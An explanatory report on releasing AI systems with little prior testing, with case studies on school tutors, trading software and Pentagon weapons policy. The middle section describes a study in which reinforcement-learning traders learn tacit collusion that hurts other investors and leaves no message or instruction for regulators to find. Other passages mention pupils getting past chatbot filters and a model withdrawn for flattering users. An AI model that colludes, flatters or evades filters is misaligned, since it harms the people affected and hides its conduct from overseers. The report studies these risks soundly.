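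The university's Centre for Ethics also assessed the risks for the programme between January and June 2026. AI Leap lists the 12 risks the centre identified, including less reliable marks, weaker relationships between teachers and pupils, leaked data and a price rise by a foreign supplier. These are scenarios, and the centre did not measure how often any of them happens.

### El Salvador's agreement with xAI

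El Salvador introduced digital tutors in 10 schools in 2024 and has since extended them to about 1,000, according to Canal 12's *Banco Mundial destaca la inteligencia artificial en la educación*. Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) reports that the World Bank is backing the expansion, which aims to reach about 500,000 pupils. In December 2025 the government also announced an agreement with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to give more than a million pupils in more than 5,000 state schools access to its chatbot Grok within two years. Infobae's *Estudiantes del sector público salvadoreño tendrán tutor gratuito con IA* (2026) reports that the two sides will develop the rules on safety, auditing and governance during the rollout.

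In September 2026 President Nayib Bukele presented results from 171 pilot schools. Pupils who used the virtual tutors scored above the national average in reading, mathematics and science, and teacher attendance rose from 76% to 97%, according to San Marino RTV's *AI a scuola*. The rise in attendance alone could explain much of the improvement. The pilot also introduced teacher training and new teaching methods, according to Graterol's *Bukele apuesta por la inteligencia artificial*. Comparing the pilot schools with the national average is fair only if they were typical to begin with. The programme began before the agreement with xAI, so its results may not apply to Grok.

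The growth from 10 schools to 171 and then to 1,000 looks like a staged release. If the government drew lots to decide which schools joined next, it could compare them with the schools still waiting and get better evidence at little cost. San Marino RTV reports that the program will ultimately be judged on the 2029 results of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. If the rollout keeps to its schedule, every state school will have had Grok for more than a year by then, so there will be no similar schools without it to compare them with.

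### England's product safety standards

England's Department for Education published standards for what AI products for schools should do in January 2025, and a year later it added sections on thinking skills, emotional development, mental health and manipulation. Discussions with more than 1,000 pupils informed the new version, according to *Generative AI in Education* (2026). The standards are guidance for developers and suppliers, not a law like the European Union's AI Act.

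A product like GPT Base would not meet the standards on thinking skills in the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026). Under these standards, a product should by default start with hints or partial steps, and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should also record how often pupils ask it to do the work for them and report this to teachers. Under other sections, products should have filters that work throughout a long conversation, time limits that pupils can't bypass, and alerts to the member of staff responsible for child protection. They should also avoid flattering pupils. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 because it flattered users.

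| Aim | What a tester can check before release | What only use in schools can show |
|---|---|---|
| Block harmful content | Whether known tricks get past the filter, in several languages | What new tricks pupils invent |
| Protect thinking skills | Whether the product gives the answer before an attempt | Whether pupils learn more, or go to another chatbot |
| Prevent emotional dependence | Whether time limits hold and the wording avoids posing as a person | Whether some pupils still grow attached over months |
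| Respond to distress | Whether a test message about self-harm triggers an alert | How many real cases the product misses |

A tester could have typed "What is the answer?" and found within a minute that GPT Base gave answers away. But before the Turkish trial, nobody could be sure that this was harmful enough to forbid. A checklist can apply the findings of earlier trials to every new version with little effort, but it is much less useful against a harm that no one has studied yet. Meeting the checklist also does not guarantee better results, since GPT Tutor followed the rule about hints and still did not raise exam scores.

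The standards partly allow for this. They ask developers to publish a plan for a product's effects on child development, with outcome measures and review dates, and to support any claims with "robust and transparent evidence". They don't require a randomised trial or set a minimum effect on learning. Some of the wording is also open to interpretation, such as whether a pupil who types a few random numbers has made a genuine attempt. The department and the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* have asked for examples of what the standards mean in practice.

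### Pupils who already use chatbots

The main argument for moving quickly is that pupils were already using AI before their schools adopted it. A study in early 2024 found that 90% of Estonian upper-secondary pupils had used AI for learning, a year before AI Leap began. Ten months later, 47% of teachers had never used AI in their work, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026). Estonia's education minister, Kristina Kallas, made the same point in a speech quoted by the Greek newspaper To Vima, saying that every child could download ChatGPT to a phone.

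This changes what a school's AI tutor should be compared with. If pupils would otherwise use a textbook, the Turkish results give no reason to adopt even the version with guardrails, since its pupils did no better on the exam. But pupils with the guarded version scored about 5 points out of 100 higher than those with an ordinary chatbot, so if pupils already use one at home, a school that delays leaves them with the worse tool. They benefit only if they switch to the school's tutor, which the Estonian usage figures make doubtful. The argument is also much weaker for giving a chatbot to young children who don't yet use one.

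Haste does not explain the lack of a trial beforehand either. The Turkish experiment detected a loss after only four sessions per class, and the British and Nigerian trials took six or seven weeks. Estonia had about six months between its announcement and the start of the school year, enough for a trial of that length if a suitable app had been ready. Such a trial would not have revealed a decline in skills that builds up over several years. To detect that, a school system has to keep some exams free of AI and follow the same pupils over those years.

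## Financial markets: Knight Capital's 45 minutes and the testing of AI traders

Faulty trading software can ruin a firm in under an hour. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American broker, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Its software followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, so this was not a failure of AI, but it shows how an automated system can go wrong on release. Ordinary controls would have stopped it, but they offer much less protection if many firms' AI traders respond to the same event in the same way. No regulator appears to have completed a stress test of that scenario.

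### The eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. One of its systems, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, describes what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

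Knight wrote new code to take part in a programme for small investors' orders that the New York Stock Exchange was about to open. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It reused Power Peg's flag, a marker on an order that selects which function will run. The flag would start the new function on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server with the old code.

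By then Power Peg was also broken. It had once counted the shares already traded, so that it would stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.

Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

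On 1 August the seven updated servers processed their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and, without the counter, kept sending orders long after the customers' requests had been filled. The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

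Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, technicians searched for the cause while SMARS stayed connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and Power Peg started running on those as well.

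### Correct code and a failed deployment

Testing the new code would not have revealed the problem, because the new code worked. The failure came from a combination that nobody tested: old code on one server, a reused flag and a missing counter. Small chances of error also add up across servers. If a technician installs software correctly 99% of the time, the chance of getting all eight servers right is 0.99^8, or about 92%. If a second technician catches nine out of ten mistakes, that chance rises to about 99%.

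Installing the code in stages did not help either, because a staged release can reveal a fault only if each stage gets real use. The exchange's programme did not open until 1 August, so the servers updated in July had probably not yet received any orders that used the new function.

Knight Capital's failure was due to haste, not to a risk that couldn't be measured. Comparing the files on its eight servers would have taken minutes, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the failure.

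Several limits could also have contained the damage. The unwanted positions built up in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any system that could block orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit could have stopped the trading almost at once. Knight relied instead on people watching a screen that did not show the limits, produced no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

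A federal regulation, the market access rule, already required brokers to block such orders before they reached an exchange. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls against the rule in 2011 and found them sufficient, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Fourteen months after the failure, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement case under the rule.

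### Which controls stop which errors

*Pre-trade limits* check each order before it leaves the firm. Under the market access rule, a broker must block orders that are far too large, badly priced or apparently duplicated, or that would take the firm past a preset capital limit.

A *kill switch* cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has argued that every trading algorithm needs one, along with internal stop limits and human oversight. But somebody has to decide to use a kill switch, and Knight had given its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* therefore lists controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

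*Circuit breakers* are trading halts imposed by the exchanges. In the United States, trading in a single stock pauses for five minutes if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average. All share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Knight's error barely moved the market as a whole, because Knight was buying some stocks and selling others.

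In the United States, exchanges must test their critical systems, but ordinary brokers work mainly under the market access rule and industry guidance, and no regulator approves an algorithm before its first use. In the European Union, rules in force since 2018 require trading firms to test algorithms away from the live market, limit the size and number of orders when a new one starts, and have a kill switch. Firms must also test their systems every year at twice the highest message traffic of the previous six months. Knight's new algorithm would probably have passed its test, but a cap on its first live orders could have limited the loss if the cap had covered every order SMARS sent.

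| Control | One firm's error | Many firms reacting alike |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Stop it, if they block orders automatically | Little use, because each order may be within its limits |
| Kill switch | Ends it once somebody acts | Removes sellers, but may remove buyers too |
| Testing by the firm | Finds faults in the version tested | Misses the effect of other firms' software |
| Pause in one stock | Limits the price damage | Helps if the selling is confined to a few stocks |
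| Market-wide circuit breaker | Seldom triggered | Gives buyers time to return, but the selling may resume |

Testing each firm separately misses the second kind of failure because the danger depends on how many firms behave alike. Suppose a fund's software sells shares when the market falls, and its sales push the market down a further 0.05% for every 1% fall. The extra fall causes more selling, and so on, so a 1% fall becomes 1/(1 − 0.05)%, or about 1.05%. Anyone testing the software on its own would find it harmless.

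If n funds use similar software, the 1% fall becomes 1/(1 − 0.05n)%. With ten funds it is 2%, with fifteen it is 4%, and with nineteen it is 20%. With twenty, the selling continues until other investors step in. No fund has broken a limit, and all the software works as designed. A fund could foresee this only if it knew what software its competitors were running.

Fast automated selling has had this effect before. On 6 May 2010 American share indexes dropped by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. An automatic five-second pause in trading of stock-index futures (contracts on the future level of the index) helped end the fall. Longer pauses do not always stop a fall. The market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, and on one of those days the S&P 500 still closed 12% down.

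### Traders that learn to collude

AI traders that learn from experience may also affect each other in ways that no one intended. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which a few traders know more than the others about an asset's value. These better-informed traders have a reason to limit their buying, because heavy buying drives up the price they pay.

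A simple example shows why holding back is hard to sustain. Two traders know that a share is worth $1.20 more than its price. The price rises by one cent for every 1,000 shares they buy, and both pay the final price.

| Shares bought by A | Shares bought by B | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 30,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 45,000 | 30,000 | $20,250 | $13,500 |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |

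The two traders earn the most together if each buys 30,000 shares, but either could then earn more by buying extra. Competition leads them to buy 40,000 each, at which point neither can earn more by changing its order alone. Economists call it collusion when traders keep their profits above that competitive level. Other investors then trade at less accurate prices. In this example, the price rises by 60 cents instead of 80, which leaves it further from the share's true value.

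Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with programs that learn by trial and error from rewards, a method called *reinforcement learning*. Each program keeps a score for every possible trade in each situation, usually chooses the trade with the best score, occasionally tries another, and updates the score according to its profit. Yang (2025) describes the setting as an endlessly repeated version of a standard trading model from 1985, in a discussion also titled *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. The programs could not communicate and nobody instructed them to cooperate, but their profits settled above the competitive level.

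This happened in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, the programs could tell from an unusual price that one of them had traded too aggressively. They learned to respond by trading aggressively too, which made cheating unprofitable. When random trading was heavy, they could not detect cheating, but they became cautious anyway because of a flaw in how they learned. A program that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck gave that trade a low score and stopped trying it, so it never discovered that the trade was profitable on average. If good luck made the score too high, the program kept making the trade and corrected the score.

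Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the study itself reports none. This is a fair criticism of the word, and it matters in court because competition law usually requires an agreement. But other investors still bear the cost, and a regulator who searched these programs for messages or instructions to collude would find nothing.

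The experiment shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it would be. The programs played the same game for a very long time against the same few opponents. In real markets, firms replace their software, new competitors arrive and news changes what works. These changes should make quiet cooperation harder to learn. But a firm that tested its AI trader only on past prices could miss the problem, because past prices do not react to its trades.

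### Herding among language models

Some evidence suggests that AI traders may move together less than people do, although the fear of sudden joint selling assumes that they will move together. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding, using large language models in place of human volunteers.

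In a typical game of this kind, an asset is equally likely to end up worth $100 or nothing. Traders take turns, and each receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at $50. If the first trader buys, everyone can infer that the hint was good, and the price rises to $70. If the second trader then gets a bad hint, the two hints cancel out, so this trader should value the asset at $50 and sell at $70. A trader who buys anyway because the first one did is herding.

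Hansen and Lee found that the models relied mostly on their own information and made more rational decisions than people. They suggest that wider use of AI advice could therefore lead to fewer price bubbles.

Copying others is sometimes rational. If two traders have bought but the price has risen only to $60, a third should buy even with a bad hint, because two good hints and one bad one make the asset worth $70. Models explicitly told to maximise profit could be led to herd in this way. Hansen and Lee point out that such herding makes prices more accurate but could still affect financial stability. The models also showed some human biases in other versions of the experiment.

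The separate hints may be the least realistic part of the game. If 100 traders follow independent hints, about 30 will be wrong and trade against the other 70. If all 100 use the same model to interpret the same news, they effectively share one hint, and 30% of the time they will all be wrong. They would not be copying each other, so their shared error would not qualify as herding in this experiment.

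Researchers published the original experiments years ago, so the models' training data may also have included the right answers. Neither this study nor the one on collusion reproduces the pressure of borrowed money, which can force a real fund to sell when prices fall, whatever its software recommends.

### What regulators know and have tested

Regulators know more about how many firms use AI than about how it would behave in a crisis. In October 2026 the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a survey with 196 respondents. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 86% of them used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, though the mix of firms and the questions had changed.

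Of the 105 firms that gave more detailed answers, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2%, about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), human traders said that the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would keep them in work for a while. However, the number of firms using agents is a poor measure of the danger, because one large trading firm can affect a market more than fifty small ones.

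The House of Commons Treasury Committee has criticised regulators' "wait and see" approach to AI and called for AI-specific stress tests, Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports. A stress test estimates how firms would cope with a severe hypothetical shock. The committee published its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), in January 2026. Its inquiry received 84 written submissions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

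Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the criticism in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She agreed that stress tests are valuable and listed related work: analysis of how AI might affect the economy and markets, AI scenarios for cyber and operational tests, and work with foreign counterparts to simulate herding. None of these is yet a stress test of how the financial system would cope with AI traders.

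The simulations come closest. The partners are the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and Germany's Bundesbank, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. They are also considering market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches to limit trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. One simulation, Project Logos, puts AI agents in charge of investment portfolios in an artificial market, and was still under way in November 2026. Officials can add copies of the same model to such a simulation and see how many it takes before sales by one trigger sales by the rest. The results will still depend on how realistically the simulated investors behave.

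In October 2026 the Bank of England was considering AI as the subject of its next system-wide exercise but had not decided, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Its current exercise includes a fall in the value of AI companies, which tests whether investors could survive losses on AI, not whether AI traders would make a crash worse.

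In November the Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole British financial system, judged that the system's most important functions still made limited use of AI agents. It warned that agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and sales of investments even when each one worked as intended. The same month Hall said trading agents might collude, amplify price swings and make it harder to find buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

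The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, on matters such as management oversight, testing and incident management. Most are steps a single firm can take. The board has made AI one of its priorities for 2027 and will publish its final work programme early that year, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026).

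### Whether existing rules are enough

The Bank's rules are "technology-agnostic", so they apply to a firm's risks whatever software it uses. Many firms that replied to a 2022 consultation saw no regulatory barrier to safe adoption, and Breeden says the industry has welcomed this approach. The FCA told Parliament in October 2026 that it was not asking for new powers over AI. Knight's failure partly supports this approach. A duplicated order is equally dangerous whether a fixed program or an AI agent sends it, and the American rule against such orders was already in force. But Knight had not complied with the rule for a year, and the SEC acted only after the loss.

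The case for relying on existing rules is weaker when the danger comes from many firms at once. By June Breeden herself was saying regulators must keep asking whether technology-agnostic rules are still enough. Britain can also supervise suppliers that many firms depend on, through its critical third parties regime, but by April 2026 the Treasury had not brought any company under it. CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reports that a minister expected the first decisions before the end of the year.

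The FCA says that firms' existing duty to report major incidents will soon extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

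## Battlefields: the Pentagon's decision to put speed first

The US Department of Defense writes most of its own rules on when a weapon is ready, whereas banks and brokers answer to regulators. In January 2026 the department decided to get AI to its forces faster and to treat slow testing as an obstacle. The case for speed is serious, because a weapon that arrives after the enemy has changed tactics may be useless. But the policy depends on noticing mistakes quickly, and in October a government review found that some project officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems once they were in use.

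### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the defence department, set out the strategy in a six-page memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. The memo calls for an "AI-first" fighting force and begins with seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. Agent Network develops AI agents to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Ender's Foundry builds simulations, Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant deals with deterrence. GenAI.mil gives about three million staff access to commercial AI models, and Enterprise Agents automates office work.

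| What the memo orders | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Each service, command and agency picks at least three more projects to speed up | 30 days |
| Each of the seven projects gives a first demonstration by its users | 6 months |
| The newest commercial models reach the forces | 30 days after public release |
| AI contracts include standard "any lawful use" wording | 180 days |

Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's AI work, to measure how fast the projects are deployed and to report monthly. The office must also measure how much people use each system and how the system affects missions. Future funding will depend mainly on those last two measures. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. The memo includes no measure of the errors that matter most in combat, such as wrongly identified targets.

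It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with rules on contracts, hiring and data. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", as Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

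The memo's central claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend, but the memo doesn't define the word. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Hegseth used almost the same sentence in the speech, straight after complaining about slow staffing and committee cycles. So by "alignment" he may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. Under either meaning, the department accepts less checking before release.

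### When speed reduces risk

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race, and that the side that learns faster will win. Test results can also become outdated quickly in war. In Ukraine both armies have changed their drones and jammers within weeks, so a six-month trial may show how well a drone copes with jamming the enemy no longer uses. And delay causes deaths, as it does with self-driving cars, because soldiers keep using worse equipment in the meantime.

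Suppose a new drone detector would save an average of two soldiers a month and takes three months to test. Waiting for the test would mean six more deaths on average. But there is also a one-in-ten chance that the detector has a hidden fault that would kill 100 people before anyone found it. That risk amounts to ten deaths on average, so a test that reliably finds the fault is worth the wait. A test that finds it only half the time would prevent five deaths on average, fewer than the six caused by waiting, so the army would do better to skip it. A slow, poor test really is a barrier, then, but nobody can make this comparison without estimating how often the system fails, and that estimate usually comes from testing.

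Learning from use also requires somebody to notice the mistakes. A robotaxi crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report. If software marks a civilian lorry as a missile launcher and an aircraft destroys it, the military may record the strike as a success. Hegseth wants feedback from operators "within days not years". Operators will quickly report a drone that crashes or a screen that freezes, but they may never learn of a wrong identification.

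Early mistakes have to stay small as well. A drone that one platoon tries out can do limited damage, but a fault in a commercial model that the whole force adopts within 30 days could affect many units at once. The race argument also assumes that rivals won't respond by cutting their own testing. If they did, both sides would have less reliable weapons and neither would have gained much.

Much of the department's AI use carries little of this risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, says AI has drastically cut the time it takes to write mandatory reports to Congress (Fortune, 2026). People can correct a bad report, so the 30-day target makes more sense for GenAI.mil than for Agent Network.

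A later memo on equipment for stopping enemy drones, which Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, handles the trade-off better. It tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, and officials are to give interim approval when tests point to low or manageable risk. These rules cut paperwork but still rely on test results. They lean towards approval, since anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation.

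### How the Pentagon normally tests weapons

American weapons normally go through *developmental testing*, in which engineers check whether the design meets its specifications, and *operational testing*, in which ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as possible. Congress created an independent office in 1983 to oversee the operational tests. The law also requires a form of staged release, in which a major weapons programme can build only small batches until operational testing is complete and the office's director has reported on the results.

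The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive this law. But the law covers only major programmes, and the department buys much of its AI as commercial software under ordinary contracts.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the test office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work. The armed services run the tests themselves, so the cut did not stop any test directly. But it left fewer independent staff to judge whether test plans are realistic and to report bad results, just before the department began speeding up its use of AI.

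Testing can also be made faster without being made weaker. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared Pentagon policy with the methods of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly during development using digital models, and regularly ask users for feedback. The Pentagon's policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

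### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve every attack.

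Testers must show that an autonomous weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat it. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the limits its commanders have set, it must stop or get an operator's input. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. Human-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden attack can be exempt from these reviews.

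Changes to the software also require new tests. This is hard to reconcile with the January strategy, because a weapon that ran on a commercial AI model and received each new version within 30 days would need retesting almost continuously. The tests would have to be very quick, or the weapon would have to keep using an older model.

The directive is department policy, so the department can change it without Congress. In early June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. That period ended in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous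 weapons" means.

In April the Pentagon approved revised guidance on choosing targets. The revision anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and allows that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Starting each attack requires a person to make a decision, but a person who only monitors the software has the same job as a driver supervising a Tesla and is likely to become less attentive as the software improves.

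### Ten projects out of more than 300

On 14 October 2026 the GAO published a review of how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI, which include oversight, verification and monitoring of systems in use. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way. The GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten projects, which had tasks that included identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

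Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Four said the project's requirements did not align with the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, KJZZ reports.

Ten projects are too few to give a reliable rate for all 300. The GAO did not choose them at random, and even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with anything from about 7% to 65% of all projects. Some projects were at an early stage, when a monitoring plan might not exist yet. Most teams had taken at least first steps towards applying the principles. Careful teams should identify risks before deployment, so the six projects with known risks are not necessarily worse than the other four.

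The answers about monitoring are more worrying. The department plans to find problems by giving systems to operators and updating the systems quickly, which fails for any system whose mistakes nobody records.

The Pentagon also has few staff to help teams apply the principles. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible AI plan by April. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that a working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that four parts of the department ran into problems in that period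 that joint discussion could have eased.

The lapse in meetings began before Hegseth took office, so his strategy cannot explain all of the neglect. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that uses radar and computers to find, classify and shoot down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Its software followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, but the episode is the best-documented example of how a weapon can perform well in tests and still make rare, deadly errors.

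On 23 March, Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen. Days later, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto the aircraft, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, the system misclassified an American F/A-18 Hornet as a ballistic missile, and Patriot crews launched missiles that killed the pilot.

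The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found several causes. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered many types from around the world rather than the few that Iraq might have. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have answered a coded radio signal from the battery, had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so its crew had poor information about what else was in the air. The crew had been trained mainly to recognise threats in general, not to spot false alarms.

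In January 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's wider performance. It found that the identification system had often worked badly in training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it properly. It also criticised the way crews used Patriot, which ran largely automatically. The army had trained them to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack that left no time to think, but Iraq fired few missiles. The task force recommended giving operators more control. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, later wrote that operational tests had also revealed misclassified targets, and that the army had neither solved the problem nor prepared crews for it.

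An exercise would have been unlikely to produce an actual shootdown. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the main fighting, and Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,500 missions. At that rate, an exercise with 1,000 friendly flights would have had about a 5% chance of at least one shootdown. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 61,500 friendly flights without a shootdown to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was no higher than one in 20,500.

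The mix of targets makes the problem worse. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in the war, and there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each one. If the software had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would still have raised about four false alarms alongside nine correct warnings, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. In a test with 50 aircraft and 50 missiles, the same software would almost certainly have raised no false alarms.

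So testing could not have measured the rate of friendly fire in advance, but it had revealed the faults that made friendly fire possible. The army could have narrowed the criteria, repaired the identification system and practised handling false alarms without knowing the exact rate. Those remedies are harder to apply to a weapon that uses machine learning. The British inquiry identified a written rule that was too broad, but a neural network that misidentifies an aircraft may have no such rule for engineers to narrow.

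### Combat performance as a test

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer. The team setting it up, Project Agincourt, wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A 30 November memo set a 7 January deadline for nominating its commander. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command needs authority from Congress but that, according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if legislation does not come.

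The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in an October letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the military buys in quantity and which it drops. MeriTalk reports that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". The letter gave no start date for operational testing.

Combat's great advantage as a test is that it takes place in real operating conditions, against an enemy who is trying to win. It is also hard to cheat. A drone that works on a test range but fails under jamming will soon lose its buyers.

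But combat is much better at showing whether a weapon hits its target than whether the target was the right one. Patriot hit at least eight of the nine ballistic missiles it engaged in 2003, and on that record the army would have wanted more Patriots. Mistakes that kill civilians are easier to overlook than friendly fire, which comes to light because a missing aircraft has a known crew.

The samples are also small. If a new drone makes 100 attacks and every target proves to be correct, its rate of wrong targets could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 attacks would hit about 300 wrong targets. Combat performance could support a staged release if commanders gradually expanded each system's use and investigated a sample of its strikes. Without those investigations, the results would mostly show which weapons are effective.

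### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The strategy's "any lawful use" wording soon led to a conflict with Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was using. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, warned contractors of tension between such wording and the usual limits on commercial AI. Anthropic had two such limits and would not allow Claude to control fully autonomous weapons or be used for mass surveillance of Americans. Talks broke down early in 2026, and on 3 March Hegseth excluded the company's products from the department's supply chain.

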